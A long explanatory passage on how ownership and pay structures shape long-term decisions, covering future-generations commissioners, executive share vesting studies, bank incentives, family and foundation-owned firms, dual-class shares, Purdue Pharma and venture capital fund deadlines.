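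The strong office does better if the important decisions come soon. Over the first five years, it would improve about 13 decisions on average, and the weak one fewer than five. A weak but durable office therefore suits problems that build up slowly, such as ill health or habitat loss, but is a poor choice if the worst mistakes are likely to happen in the next few years.

Three cases can't establish that power shortens an office's life. Israel fits the idea, but Hungary's reform also affected ombudsmen with quite different jobs. The Welsh office has outlasted the other two, but Labour led the Welsh Government from the passing of the Act until May 2026, so until then the office had never had to deal with a new governing party. Whom an office can obstruct may also matter as much as how strong its powers are. Israel's commissioner could obstruct the members of parliament who would decide whether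 the office continued, while the Welsh commissioner mainly challenges councils, health boards and ministers.

The new Welsh Government has inherited a pledge by Plaid Cymru, the Welsh nationalist party, to review the Act with the commissioner. The Senedd committee wants any changes in force before the 2030 election. It proposed letting the commissioner take public bodies to court over decisions that conflict with the Act, but rejected much stronger enforcement powers because they might damage the commissioner's relationship with those bodies. It also suggested that the Senedd appoint and fund the commissioner, in time for Walker's successor. That would end ministers' control of the budget, but the Senedd could still neglect the office, as the Knesset neglected a commissioner chosen by its own committee.

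## Chief executives and the vesting of their shares

The commissioners for future generations in Israel, Hungary and Wales had a legal duty to consider the distant future. Company boards more often rely on financial incentives. They pay chief executives largely in shares that can't be sold for years, which should give executives a reason to look after the company for at least that long.

### From grant to sale

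A board may grant its chief executive shares, or options to buy shares later at a fixed price. Suppose it grants 90,000 shares in March 2026. With cliff vesting, all 90,000 become the executive's own on one date, perhaps in March 2029. With graded vesting, 30,000 vest each March. Some grants vest only if the company meets a profit or share-price target. An executive who leaves early usually forfeits whatever has not vested.

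Executives tend to sell soon after vesting, and *Equity Vesting and Investment* (Edmans, Fang and Lewellen, 2016) gives several reasons. An executive's salary and savings both depend on one company, so selling spreads the risk. Vested shares count as income and create a tax bill. Many boards also require executives to keep a minimum holding, and newly vested shares take them above it. Listed companies' shares are easy to sell, unlike those that founders and staff hold in most private startups.

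The vesting date matters more than the number of shares because it determines which share price the executive cares about. Suppose postponing a research project would raise the share price by $0.50 this quarter, because profits look better, and lower it by $1 in three years, when the company has no new product. An executive about to sell 100,000 shares would gain $50,000 by postponing, while one whose 100,000 shares vest in three years would lose $100,000. Doubling the number of shares would double the gain and the loss but change neither decision. An executive with both kinds of shares would gain from postponing only if more than two-thirds of them were for sale now.

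Investors may expect executives to inflate profits and still fail to prevent it. In Jeremy Stein's 1989 model, investors allow for inflated profits but executives inflate them anyway, just as governors neglect the roads in Bonfiglioli and Gancia's model. Evidence in an early draft of *Equity Vesting and Managerial Myopia* (Edmans, Fang and Lewellen, 2013) fits this account: the share price reacted less favourably to the same reported profit when more of the chief executive's equity was vesting.

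### Vesting dates and investment

Edmans and colleagues looked at how much equity was due to vest in each quarter. Boards had mostly fixed the vesting dates years earlier, so the dates were unlikely to reflect the company's current prospects. Comparing executives who sell shares with those who don't would be misleading, because an executive who privately knows that the company's prospects are poor may both sell shares and cut investment, even if neither decision causes the other.

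The data cover 26,724 quarters at American listed companies and come from pay disclosures for 2006 to 2010. Nothing vested in 62% of those quarters, which made it possible to compare the same company in quarters with and without vesting. Investment here means research and development (R&D) plus net capital spending, relative to the company's assets. R&D is tempting to cut because its cost reduces profit immediately, while its benefits take years to appear.

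When the value of vesting equity was one standard deviation higher, chief executives sold about $140,000 more in shares that quarter, 16% of the average amount. Investment growth fell by an annualised 0.2% of assets, or 11% of the average investment ratio. For the median company, with assets of $856 million, that is about $1.8 million a year.

Chief executives also told investors good news in time to benefit from it. Companies issued positive profit forecasts more often, but not negative ones, in quarters when more of the chief executive's equity was vesting. The share price beat the market by an average of 2.5% around a positive forecast, and chief executives sold about $958,000 of shares in the following 20 trading days. The forecast therefore earned the average executive about $24,000. That is small compared with the cut in investment, though executives have other ways to spread good news.

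The effect is probably modest because executives who did lasting damage to the company would usually lose more on the shares that vested later than they gained on the earlier ones. On average, $785,000 of equity vested in a quarter, while another $5.7 million was due to vest in later years.

### When cutting investment is right

A cut in investment does not prove that an executive is short-sighted. Some chief executives spend too much on projects that make the company bigger but not more valuable, and attention to the share price may restrain them. Boards might also schedule shares to vest when they expect good projects to run out, in which case investment would fall anyway.

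Edmans and colleagues tested both explanations. The result held when they counted only grants at least two years old, and boards could hardly have predicted a bad quarter that far ahead. If executives were cutting waste, other costs should have fallen too, but they did not change relative to sales. The cuts were larger where big investors, who have more reason to study a company's long-term value, owned less of the company. Some of the lost investment growth returned over the next three quarters, which suggests executives were delaying worthwhile projects. None of these tests is conclusive, because the researchers could not see which projects executives had cut or what those projects would have earned.

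*The Long-Term Consequences of Short-Term Incentives* (Edmans, Fang and Huang, 2019) studied acquisitions and share buybacks, in which a company buys its own shares, between 2006 and 2015. Both can raise the share price quickly. In quarters when an executive's vesting equity was one standard deviation higher, the chance of a buyback rose by 1.2 percentage points from a base of 37.5%, and the chance of an acquisition rose by 0.6 points from 15.8%.

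When more of a chief executive's equity was vesting, the annualised return was 0.61% higher over the two quarters around a buyback, but 1.11% lower in the following year and 0.75% lower in the year after that. For acquisitions, the return was 1.47% higher at first and between 0.37% and 0.79% lower in each of the next four years, although the second-year difference could be due to chance. Chief executives also sold their own shares soon after the company's buybacks, which is hard to explain if they thought the shares were undervalued. But other researchers have found that the average buyback is followed by good long-run returns, so these buybacks may have been worse than average without being harmful.

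Edmans and colleagues illustrate the danger with Bazaarvoice, an American software company that bought its closest competitor, PowerReviews, in June 2012. Bazaarvoice's share price rose above $20, and its officers and directors sold $90 million of shares. In January 2013 the Justice Department sued Bazaarvoice under competition law. The company had to sell PowerReviews, and its share price fell below $7. Executives had written internally that the purchase would leave them with "literally, no other competitors", so they probably knew a lawsuit was likely.

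### An accounting rule that shortened the wait

Ladika and Sautner, in *Managerial Short-Termism and Investment*, used an accounting change as a sharper test. In 2004 American accounting authorities adopted a rule, FAS 123-R, that made companies deduct the cost of stock options from their profits, including options granted years earlier that had not yet vested. Companies could avoid the charge on these older options by letting them vest before the rule took effect, and 723 did so. Their chief executives' incentives from unvested equity fell by 78%, the largest drop at these companies in ten years.

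Companies had an accounting reason to change the vesting dates, but those that did so might still have differed from the rest. The rule's start date helps avoid this problem because the deadline for acting depended on a company's financial year. The rule applied from the first financial year beginning after 15 June 2005, so a company whose year ended in December had to act by the end of 2005, while one whose year ended in March could wait until early 2006. Most companies had chosen their financial years long before, for reasons unrelated to the rule. If vesting affects investment, the December companies should have cut spending in 2005 and the March companies a year later.

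Total investment fell by $14 million at the median company that sped up vesting, and chief executives whose incentives had shortened most made larger cuts. Soon afterwards their companies reported higher profits and beat analysts' forecasts more often, and their share prices rose for a time. Over the next year the chief executives exercised 65% more options and sold most of the resulting shares.

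This is better evidence of cause and effect than the study of ordinary vesting dates, but Ladika and Sautner point out that it describes only companies whose decision depended on the deadline, and that others might have responded differently. The restrictions were also removed suddenly, when executives had expected them to last for years, so a board that shortened vesting periods gradually might see a smaller effect.

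### Making executives wait longer

Shareholder votes provide evidence that longer horizons change decisions. *Does a Long-Term Orientation Create Value?* (Flammer and Bansal, 2017) examines 808 proposals that asked American companies to pay executives more in restricted shares, restricted options or other long-term awards. Like the study of Italian mayors, it compares narrow defeats with narrow wins, such as a proposal that shareholders of the telecommunications company Lucent Technologies passed in 2005 with 50.1% of the vote.

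On the day of the vote, share prices rose 1.14 percentage points more at companies where a proposal narrowly passed than at those where it narrowly failed. At the median company in the sample, the difference was worth about $160 million. Where the proposal passed, profits dipped slightly in the first year and rose after two years. These companies also spent more on research and obtained more patents, including more that led nowhere and more that other inventors cited heavily.

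Only 65 of the votes fell within five points of the threshold, and most of the companies were large and already had activist shareholders. The votes were also not binding, although long-term pay rose after proposals passed. The study still suggests that shareholders gain when executives wait longer for their pay.

Scores for the treatment of employees and the environment also rose, but this may not mean that a longer horizon helps outsiders. The scoring firm, KLD, relied partly on questionnaires and company reports, and the score Flammer and Bansal used added up a company's strengths without subtracting its failings. A company could therefore improve its score by starting a recycling programme while its factories released as much pollution as before.

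Longer vesting can also make executives more short-sighted. Laux (2011), in *Stock Option Vesting Conditions, CEO Turnover, and Myopic Investment*, models a board that may replace the chief executive before the options vest. Suppose an executive would lose $10 million of unvested shares if dismissed, and one bad year raises the chance of dismissal by 10 percentage points. The bad year then costs the executive $1 million on average, which is a strong reason to cut research to avoid it. Jenter and Lewellen found that poor performance does account for many chief executives' departures. A board could let dismissed executives keep their unvested shares, but executives would then have less reason to work hard.

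### Bank chiefs before the 2008 crisis

The investment studies cover ordinary business decisions whose results appear within a few years. The 2008 financial crisis shows how share pay works when the danger is rare and large. Many people blamed the crisis on bankers who gained from short-term profits and had little at stake if their banks failed.

*Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis* (Fahlenbrach and Stulz, 2010) tested whether having more at stake made chief executives careful, by comparing how 95 large American financial companies did in the crisis. At the end of 2006, the median chief executive held shares and options worth more than eight times that year's pay. Banks whose chief executives held larger stakes did worse. A stake one standard deviation larger in dollars was associated with a share return 9.6 percentage points lower and a return on equity 10.5 points lower. The link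 was weaker when the stake was measured as the percentage of the bank that the executive owned. Neither options nor large cash bonuses explained which banks did badly.

Paying executives in shares can't make them avoid a danger they don't believe in. Most of the chief executives didn't see the crisis coming, and more than three-quarters reported no sales of their shares during it. Their average loss on their shares was $31.5 million, and the median was $5.1 million.

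Executives who understood the risk could still have taken it on their shareholders' behalf. The average bank in the sample had about $6.70 of shareholders' money for every $100 of assets. Suppose such a bank makes a bet with an equal chance of gaining or losing $10. Society gains nothing on average, but shareholders either gain $10 or lose $6.70, so they come out $1.65 ahead on average. If the bet fails, creditors or taxpayers bear the other $3.30. A chief executive whose interests perfectly match the shareholders' would accept the bet. Fahlenbrach and Stulz note that an executive with a fortune in one bank may prefer to play safe, but their results don't suggest that this was enough to offset the incentive to take risks.

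The losses also look smaller over a longer period. Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann (2010), in *The Wages of Failure*, added up what the top five executives at each of two failed investment banks took out in cash bonuses and share sales between 2000 and 2008. The total was about $1.4 billion at Bear Stearns and about $1 billion at Lehman Brothers, in both cases much more than the executives' shares had been worth in 2000. The banks did not recover the bonuses when they collapsed. The executives lost a great deal in the crash but still came out well ahead. Two cases are too few to tell how common this was, but these executives were able to cash out much of their pay before the risks they took became visible.

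### Deferral and clawback

Regulators have responded with rules on when bankers receive their bonuses. Under deferral, a bank pays part of a bonus years later and can reduce it if the banker's decisions turn out badly. Under clawback, the bank demands back money it has already paid. Deferral is easier to enforce because the bank still holds the money.

Britain used to require unusually long deferral of bankers' pay. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, the highest-paid senior managers waited up to seven years and then had to keep any shares for another six to twelve months. The PRA and the Financial Conduct Authority loosened these rules in October 2025. Under the PRA's *PS21/25* (2025), the minimum wait is now four years for everyone whose decisions could put a bank at serious risk. Payments can begin after one year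 instead of three, and bankers can sell deferred shares as soon as they vest. Britain had already removed its cap on bankers' bonuses (Shamsee, Loxley and colleagues, 2025).

Under the old rules, a bank had to defer 60% of a senior manager's £1 million bonus, or £600,000. If the bank paid this in equal instalments from the third year to the seventh, £360,000 would still be at risk after four years. The new rules require the bank to defer 40% of the first £660,000 and 60% of the rest. This comes to £468,000, and the manager has all of it after four years.

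The regulators wanted to make British banks more competitive and bring the rules closer to those of other countries. They also cited PRA analysis of how long bad decisions take to come to light. About 70% of bad outcomes in recent years emerged within four years, and fewer than half within three, the period some banks had asked for. About three in ten therefore emerged later than the new four-year minimum, and the analysis can't include harms that nobody has discovered yet.

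The regulators think other rules cover these cases. Banks should freeze a banker's unpaid awards during an investigation, and can reduce awards from other years to punish an old mistake. They can also still claw back awards already paid. But freezing and reducing awards work only while the bank still owes the banker something, and many bankers will have retired or changed jobs by the time a slow risk appears. A bank can also choose a longer wait than the minimum, but may then find it harder to recruit. For listed companies generally, Britain moved in the opposite direction in 2018, when its revised Corporate Governance Code raised the minimum vesting period for executives' shares from three years to five.

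### Harm that the share price leaves out

Vesting dates change what executives do over quarters and years. Longer vesting periods would help with harms that eventually reduce the share price, but many harms to outsiders never do. Investors had no reason to mark down Bazaarvoice's shares for leaving its customers with less choice until the Justice Department made the company pay for it.

If DuPont's executives had received shares in 1984 that vested over seven years, they would have owned them all by 1991, fourteen years before the company's first large payments for its PFOA pollution. Even shares that they had to hold until 2005 would have given them little reason to stop polluting, because the pollution may still have been profitable for shareholders. Lawsuits, regulators and reputational damage can make shareholders pay for the harm a company does, but Shapira and Zingales argue that all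 three failed here partly because DuPont controlled most of the information about what it was doing.

A board can pay executives directly for reducing harm, instead of relying on the share price. *Implicit versus Explicit Contracting in Executive Compensation for Environmental and Social Performance* (Michaely, Schmid and Wang, 2024) finds that companies with explicit targets do better on precisely measurable outcomes, such as emissions. This is a correlation, and companies that already planned to cut emissions may be more likely to adopt such targets. The approach also requires a harm that can be measured every year. A bonus for avoiding rare accidents would usually go to careless executives too, just as a careless safety body would usually have a clean record.

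## Family firms, foundation-owned firms and founders with extra votes

A chief executive whose shares vest over seven years can sell them in the eighth, but some owners don't plan to sell at all. A family may intend to leave its company to its grandchildren, and a charitable foundation may exist mainly to keep one company going. Almost no chief executive can expect to have the same job in thirty years, but a family that hopes to pass on its company can expect to still own it, so it has more reason to care what happens by then. The family's wealth and often its name are also tied to the company, and its heirs will inherit any problems.

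Family owners may also do worse. They may choose the next chief executive from a handful of relatives. A family with its whole fortune in one company may turn down risky investments that shareholders with many holdings would welcome. Control also brings benefits that other shareholders don't share, such as prestige, jobs for relatives or favourable deals with the family's other businesses. Villalonga and Amit (2010) point out that shares with extra votes sell for more than ordinary shares in the same company, which suggests that investors value control for benefits beyond dividends.

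### Founders and heirs

In *Founding-Family Ownership and Firm Performance* (2003), Anderson and Reeb studied the large American companies in the S&P 500. Founding families were present in a third of these companies and held 18% of the shares. Family firms performed better than the others, especially when a family member was chief executive, though Anderson and Reeb had expected them to perform worse.

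Villalonga and Amit (2006), in *How do family ownership, control and management affect firm value?*, distinguished founders from their descendants, using all Fortune 500 companies between 1994 and 2000. Family ownership made a company more valuable only when the founder was chief executive, or was chairman with a hired chief executive. When a descendant was chief executive, the company was worth less than one with no controlling family. This is some evidence against the idea that planning for heirs makes families far-sighted, because the heirs' companies should then do well too. Founders of Fortune 500 companies are unusually able, and their ability may explain their results better than their patience does.

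Heirs may also take over at different times from hired managers, for example when business is easy. Bennedsen, Nielsen and colleagues (2006), in *Inside the Family Firm*, avoided this problem with a natural experiment in Denmark. They studied 5,334 changes of chief executive between 1994 and 2002, a third of which put a relative of the departing chief in charge. A relative took over in 39% of cases when the departing chief's first child was a boy, and in 29.4% when it was a girl. Parents did not choose the sex of their first child, and the two groups of companies were alike in size, age and profitability before the change.

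After the handover, companies in the first-born-son group did worse than those in the first-born-daughter group by at least 0.8 percentage points of operating profit relative to assets. The child's sex changed the choice of successor in only about 9.6% of companies, so those companies must account for the whole gap:

effect of a family successor = 0.8 ÷ 0.096 ≈ 8 percentage points

Bennedsen and colleagues conclude that a family successor lowers profitability by at least four percentage points, though their estimates vary with the method. That is a large loss, since the average company in the data earned 6.5% on its assets. A simple comparison of family successors with outsiders shows a gap of only 1.4 points, probably because relatives tend to take over when prospects are good.

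The estimate is imprecise, and it applies only to companies whose choice of successor depended on the child's sex. The gap was larger in fast-growing industries and those with highly skilled workers, and Bennedsen and colleagues could not detect one in industries where family successions were common. Most of the companies were also small, and those that passed to a relative had average assets of $1.4 million. A later study, *Planning for Family Succession*, finds that other relatives appear to lower performance compared with professional managers, but that the departing chief executive's own children do not.

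Bennedsen and colleagues found no sign that heirs earned lower profits because they were investing for the distant future or avoiding risks that might ruin the company. Companies with family successors did not add more assets than the others, and they were no less likely to go bankrupt. Among the less profitable half, they were more likely to fail. These comparisons cover only the first few years after a handover, so they can't rule out investments that pay off decades later.

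### Research and jobs

Spending on research is a more direct sign of a long time horizon. *Doing More with Less* (Duran, Kammerlander and colleagues, 2016) combined earlier studies and concluded that family firms spend less on innovation but get more out of it. *Are Family Firms Doing More Innovation Output With Less Innovation Input?* (Block, Hansen and Steinmetz, 2023) reproduced that result with the original method. But when the sample was enlarged to 290 papers, the method improved and the age of the companies taken into account, the difference in spending shrank to a weak negative effect and the difference in output disappeared. On average, family owners don't seem to spend more on research than other owners do.

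French family firms dismiss about 28% fewer workers each quarter than comparable companies and pay 3% to 5% less, according to IZA World of Labor's *Working in family firms*. When they have to shrink, they rely more on reduced hiring and less on dismissals. One explanation is that workers accept lower pay in return for a promise of security, which they believe because they expect the family to stay in charge. Dismissals rose when an outsider took over a family firm but not when a relative did, which fits this explanation. Heirs may therefore be more likely to keep their predecessors' promises, even though they are worse at making profits.

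*Employment and Wage Insurance within Firms* (Ellul, Pagano and Schivardi, 2014) found the same pattern in 7,822 companies in 41 countries. Where the state paid no unemployment benefit, family firms almost completely shielded jobs from swings in sales. Where benefits replaced half of a worker's pay, the protection was about a third weaker. The owners seem to offer job security in exchange for lower wages, and they offer less of it when workers need it less. The protection also weakened in banking crises, when companies could not borrow to cover their losses. Ellul and colleagues cite a study of Italy after 2008 in which family firms protected jobs near their headquarters more than other companies did.

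Comparisons of this kind make family firms look better than they are, because the ones that can last are over-represented in the data. Suppose families founded 100 companies in 1950 and ran half of them for the long term and half for quick gains. If 20 of the first group and 5 of the second are still in family hands, then 80% of the surviving family firms are run for the long term, although only half of the original firms were. Most companies also start out in family hands, so when a family sells after a quarrel or a run of bad years, its company joins the non-family firms in the comparison.

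### Pollution near home

Pollution is a better test of concern for outsiders, who have no wage bargain with the company. *Socioemotional Wealth and Corporate Responses to Institutional Pressures* (Berrone, Cruz and colleagues, 2010) compared 194 American companies that had to report their toxic emissions between 1998 and 2002. The 101 family-controlled companies had a better environmental record than the others, particularly at the local level.

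In *Unsoiled Reputations*, published in Stanford Social Innovation Review, Berrone and colleagues attribute this to the family's reputation among its neighbours, since people know whom to blame when "the face of the firm is the face of the family". DuPont's executives, whom journalists did not name, had much less to fear. If this explanation is right, the family's restraint depends on neighbours being able to see the pollution and connect it with the family. The motive would be much weaker for a colourless chemical in the water or a harm that appears after thirty years.

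Later evidence is less favourable to family firms. *Family firms and environmental performance*, a review covering 40,910 companies, finds that family involvement goes with a slightly worse environmental record. The average correlation is −0.024, so family involvement explains less than 0.1% of the variation in environmental performance between companies. The gap appears in studies of what companies did to reduce their impact, but not in studies of what they published about it. More than half of the underlying studies did not try to account for other differences between the companies that might explain the result.

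An average close to zero can hide large differences among firms. *Are family firms green?* (Miroshnychenko, Miller and colleagues, 2024) compared 1,690 listed companies in 29 countries and found that the best family firms were about as green as the best of the others, while the worst were clearly less green than the worst of the others. The gap was smaller in rich countries and in countries with strict environmental laws. That may be why a study of 22 European countries, described by the Spanish university UC3M (2025), found that family businesses emitted less greenhouse gas than others, especially when the founding generation was still in charge.

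*Controlled Firms, Preferences, and Carbon Emissions* (Dyck, Lins and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to separating patience from concern for outsiders. It collected carbon emissions for 3,769 companies in 35 countries and used language models to score how much the controlling owners cared about the environment. Compared with companies that had no controlling owner, those whose controlling owners cared little emitted about 25% more carbon, and those whose owners cared a lot emitted about the same amount. Emissions were higher still where cutting them was expensive.

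Dyck and colleagues' comparison shows a correlation, and the owners' scores may partly reflect skill at publicity. But it fits the rest of the evidence. Control lets owners act on their preferences, but long ownership does not by itself make them want to protect strangers.

### Companies owned by foundations

Families divide, run out of heirs or sell. An industrial foundation avoids these problems because it has no owners of its own. It is an independent non-profit institution that owns a company, and *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* describes preserving that company as the foundation's most important goal. Such foundations are common in northern Europe, especially Denmark, where the Carlsberg Foundation controls the brewer Carlsberg and the Novo Nordisk Foundation controls the drug company Novo Nordisk. Both companies are publicly listed, but their foundations hold shares with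 extra votes, which give each foundation roughly three-quarters of the votes with less than a third of the capital.

The Novo Nordisk Foundation took its present form in 1989, when two rival Danish insulin makers, each owned by a foundation, merged. It spends much of its income on grants to universities, hospitals and researchers. Foundation ownership has protected Novo Nordisk from takeover and let it keep investing in research when its shares did badly.

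Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues (2018) found that foundations that owned Danish companies kept their stakes longer than other owners did. Their companies replaced managers less often, carried less debt and scored higher on an index of long-term behaviour. Danish foundation-owned companies are also more likely to survive, and managers at the large ones stay longer than managers at other companies.

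Foundation-owned companies survive partly by design, since a foundation whose charter requires it to preserve a company will keep it going when another owner would sell or close it. Low debt also helps a company through bad years. But founders probably donated companies that were already doing well, and we can't tell from the data what would have happened to them under other owners. Some of the study's funders also had an interest in its findings. Thomsen and colleagues (2019) disclosed in a correction that nine industrial foundations, including Novo Nordisk's, had helped to pay for the research project behind it.

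Nobody can buy out or vote out a foundation's board, so a poor board can last a long time. IE University's *How Foundation Ownership Drives Sustainable Success* warns that this independence can lead to a lack of openness and weak supervision. Hansmann and Thomsen found that foundation-owned companies did better when the foundation kept its distance from the company's managers and behaved more like an outside investor.

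Novo Nordisk shows that a patient owner can still act quickly. In 2025, after its lead in weight-loss drugs had shrunk and its share price had fallen steeply, the company replaced a chief executive who had served for eight years. That autumn the foundation pushed through a new board and made its own chair, a former chief executive of the company, the company's chair as well. This removed much of the distance between foundation and company that Hansmann and Thomsen recommend, and it is too early to judge the results.

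None of the Danish findings measures harm to outsiders. The grants benefit many people outside the company, but a company can fund medical research from its profits and still cause harm while earning them. A charter that puts the company's survival first gives its board a reason to avoid scandals that could destroy the company, but little guidance on harms that don't threaten its survival.

### Shares with extra votes

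Dual-class shares let a founder or family keep control after selling most of the company. Suppose a founder holds 10 shares with ten votes each, and investors hold 90 shares with one vote each. The founder then has 100 of the 190 votes, or 53%, with a tenth of the shares. In 2000 the Ford family had 40% of the votes at Ford with 6% of the shares. The founders of Meta and SpaceX have also kept control this way.

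Supporters of extra votes for founders argue that outside investors can't easily judge a ten-year project, and may sell their shares or back a takeover when profits dip. Extra votes let a founder continue the project without fear of dismissal, and spend money on safety that shareholders would rather have as profit.

Extra votes also let founders keep control while bearing less of the cost of their mistakes. If the founder in the example spends $50 million of the company's money on a project that brings prestige but no return, the founder loses $5 million. A founder with 53% of the votes through ordinary shares would lose $26.5 million. Villalonga and Amit found that dual-class shares reduced the extra value founders brought to their companies.

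The benefits of giving founders extra votes seem to fade as companies age. Martijn Cremers, Beni Lauterbach and Anete Pajuste followed American companies after they went public. Those with dual-class shares started out with higher valuations than similar companies with one class, but the advantage faded and became a discount after roughly six to nine years. Hyunseob Kim and Roni Michaely also found that as dual-class companies matured, their valuations, profit margins and innovation declined relative to those of single-class companies. One reason may be that founders' knowledge becomes outdated, which would fit Limbach and colleagues' finding that a chief executive's value peaks after about a decade. Founders also tend to sell shares over the years, so they bear less of the cost of bad decisions. However, companies choose their own share structure, and founders who insist on extra votes may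 differ from others in ways that affect later performance.

This evidence has led to proposals for sunset clauses, which turn the special shares into ordinary ones after a set time. In 2018 the Council of Institutional Investors, which represents American pension funds and other large investors, asked the New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq to require this conversion within seven years of listing unless each class of shareholders voted to extend the arrangement. Lucian Bebchuk and Kobi Kastiel had argued for a similar rule with a longer period, such as ten or fifteen years. Other sunset clauses take effect when the founder dies, leaves or sells most of their shares.

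The exchanges did not adopt the seven-year rule, and dual-class shares have become more common. According to the Council, 19% of companies that listed in the United States in 2017 had them, compared with 1% in 2005. Britain allowed dual-class companies into its top listing category in 2021 on condition that the extra votes lapsed after five years, then dropped the time limit for founders in 2024.

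A founder whose control is about to expire has a short time horizon, like an official near the end of a fixed term, and may hurry through a favourite project or sell the company. When the founder's control expires, it passes to ordinary shareholders, who have no particular reason to protect outsiders. DuPont's executives answered to such shareholders. The valuation evidence supports sunset clauses as a way to protect investors, but it has little bearing on whether they would protect anyone else.

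### Purdue Pharma

Three brothers, Arthur, Mortimer and Raymond Sackler, bought a small New York drug company in 1952. Mortimer's and Raymond's families still owned its successor, Purdue Pharma, when it filed for bankruptcy in 2019. The company had no outside shareholders demanding quarterly profits, and relatives of the owners sat on its board for decades.

Purdue launched the opioid painkiller OxyContin in 1996 and promoted it as less addictive than similar drugs. In 2007 an affiliate of the company pleaded guilty to a federal crime for misleading doctors and patients about the risk of addiction. Purdue kept promoting the drug, and in 2020 the company pleaded guilty to further crimes, including paying illegal kickbacks. Prescription opioids from all manufacturers killed about 247,000 Americans between 1999 and 2019, according to the Supreme Court's opinion in *Harrington v. Purdue Pharma*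 (2024). Members of the Sackler family have denied wrongdoing.

The case for family ownership assumes that the family's wealth will stay in the company. In the decade after the 2007 guilty plea, Purdue Pharma's owners, the Sackler family, withdrew about $11 billion, roughly three-quarters of the company's assets according to the US Supreme Court. Nearly half of it went on taxes. The owners could therefore plan for their descendants without planning for the company, and the withdrawals left less money for the people suing it.

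Concern for reputation did not restrain the family in time either. Its name was on museum wings and university buildings, while the company and the drug had other names. Few members of the public connected the family with them until about 2017. The Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York removed the name from its galleries in 2021, 25 years after OxyContin went on sale. Berrone and colleagues' account of local polluters would predict this, since the people harmed could not easily see which family was responsible.

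The harm did not require family ownership. Johnson & Johnson, a listed company with widely spread shareholders, also sold opioids and agreed to pay up to $5 billion to settle claims over them, without admitting wrongdoing. Purdue is a single, extreme case, but it shows that owners who stay for generations cannot be relied on to protect the public.

In 2024 the Supreme Court rejected a settlement that would have shielded the Sacklers from further lawsuits. In November 2025 a bankruptcy judge approved a new one that requires them to give up the company and pay up to $7 billion over 15 years. The full amount would be slightly more than they kept after tax from the $11 billion they withdrew. But they have had years to invest that money, and the payments run until about 2040.

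## Venture-backed startups

Venture capitalists, who buy stakes in young private companies, usually agree on a date for leaving before they invest. The Sackler family, by contrast, owned Purdue Pharma and its predecessor for 67 years. Venture capitalists also finance much of the AI industry. AI companies received 82.7% of American venture investment by value in the first nine months of 2026, according to the National Venture Capital Association (NVCA, 2026).

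### Ten years to buy and sell

Pension funds, university endowments and other outside investors promise money to a venture capital fund, and its managers use it to buy stakes in startups. The managers must normally sell the stakes and return the money within ten years. *Investor Horizon and the Life Cycle of Innovative Firms* (Barrot, 2014) traces this arrangement to the first venture capital partnership, formed in 1958, which copied partnerships for property development and oil exploration. The time limit protects the outside investors, who might otherwise struggle to get their money back. If the investors agree, managers can usually extend a fund by a year at a time, for up to three years.

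Venture-backed startups receive money in stages. Investors might pay $3 million for a prototype and promise to consider another $15 million if it works. This limits what they lose on a bad idea, but it also gives the founders a target only a year or two away. Investors still wrote off 64% of the investments in Barrot's data, while 14% ended with the company listing on a stock exchange and 22% with a sale to another company.

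Shares or options held by startup founders and employees typically vest over four years, with none vesting until the end of the first. An engineer granted 48,000 options would get 12,000 after a year and 1,000 a month for the next three years. Investors often put founders' shares on a similar schedule. Vesting dates matter less than they do for the head of a listed company, because an engineer can leave after four years and still have to wait for an exit (a sale or listing) to get any money. Holders of these shares therefore care most about the company's value at the exit. Investors who want to sell encourage this focus. *Investor Horizon and CEO Horizon Incentives* (2009) finds that around a listing, influential shareholders who plan to sell give managers incentives to raise the company's current value.

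Exits have become harder to arrange. According to NVCA, there were 859 American "unicorns", private companies worth at least $1 billion, at the end of 2025. Its yearbook calculates that it would take 17.5 years for all of them to go public at 49 listings a year. But it also reports $106 billion of secondary sales in 2025, in which existing holders sold their stakes to other investors. Some people can therefore sell their stakes long before the company lists or finds a buyer.

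### The next fund

Venture fund managers have to prove themselves before a fund's ten years are up. They are usually paid 2% of the fund's money each year, plus 20% of the profits once returns pass a minimum of about 8% a year. Collaborative Fund's *How A 10-year Fund Life Impacts Your Startup* explains that the yearly fee shrinks after about four years, when the managers stop making new investments. So they try to raise another fund by then, usually before selling many of the first fund's companies. A stock market listing is the most visible proof of success they can offer.

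In *Grandstanding in the venture capital industry*, Gompers (1996) tested whether inexperienced venture firms list companies too soon. In a sample of 433 listings, companies backed by young venture firms were younger when they went public than those backed by established firms. The young firms had also spent less time on the companies' boards, owned smaller stakes, and timed the listings just before or during their next fundraising. Their companies sold shares further below the price they reached once trading began. If a startup sells five million shares at $20 and the price reaches $28 on the first day, the buyers gain $40 million that could have gone to the startup and its owners. Gompers argues that young firms accept this cost to build a reputation.

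A later study only partly supports this finding. Ben Amor and Kooli (2018), in a paper also titled *Grandstanding in the venture capital industry*, studied American listings and sales between 1995 and 2015. Venture firms less than six years old exited their investments after 2.7 years on average, and older firms after 4.8. Some of that gap is unavoidable, since a four-year-old firm can't have held a company for five years. The companies' own ages are better evidence. Companies backed by firms under ten years old went public at 5.6 years on average, compared with 7.5 for the rest.

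However, the young firms did not list companies closer to their next fundraising than older firms did. With the ten-year cut-off, older firms raised their next fund 14 months after a listing, while younger ones took 19 months. The study left out firms whose next fund it could not identify, so it probably misses those that tried to raise one and failed. Both studies support the idea that young firms exit early, but the evidence that they do so because of fundraising is weaker.

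Young venture firms also control little of the money today. According to NVCA, firms raising their fourth or a later fund took in 88.2% of the money raised by American venture funds in the first nine months of 2026, while first-time funds took in about 4.5%. New firms may face more pressure to show a quick success than they did in Gompers's time, but they are unlikely to be the main backers of a leading AI company.

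### Funds with less time left

An approaching deadline affects experienced firms too. Barrot studied 3,435 North American funds that made 46,673 investments between 1980 and 2010. Because nearly all funds last ten years, a fund's age shows how much time it has left, and managers can't change that to suit a promising startup. Barrot could also compare the same fund at different ages, which rules out differences in patience between fund managers as the explanation.

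Funds more than three years old invested in companies that were, on average, 3.5 years older than those younger funds chose. After controlling for other differences between funds, funds chose companies that were 8% to 16% older in their fourth year than in their first. Corporate venture funds and evergreen funds, which reinvest their profits instead of returning them by a deadline, showed no such pattern. This strengthens the case that the deadline caused it.

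Companies backed by longer-horizon funds also increased their patenting more, with a difference of roughly 17% to 25% between companies backed by first-year funds and those backed by fourth-year funds. Their later patents received slightly more citations from other patents, a common sign of importance. But their patenting was already growing faster before the investment. Longer-horizon funds seem mostly to have picked companies that were still early in their research, so the result doesn't show that patient investors make a given company more inventive.

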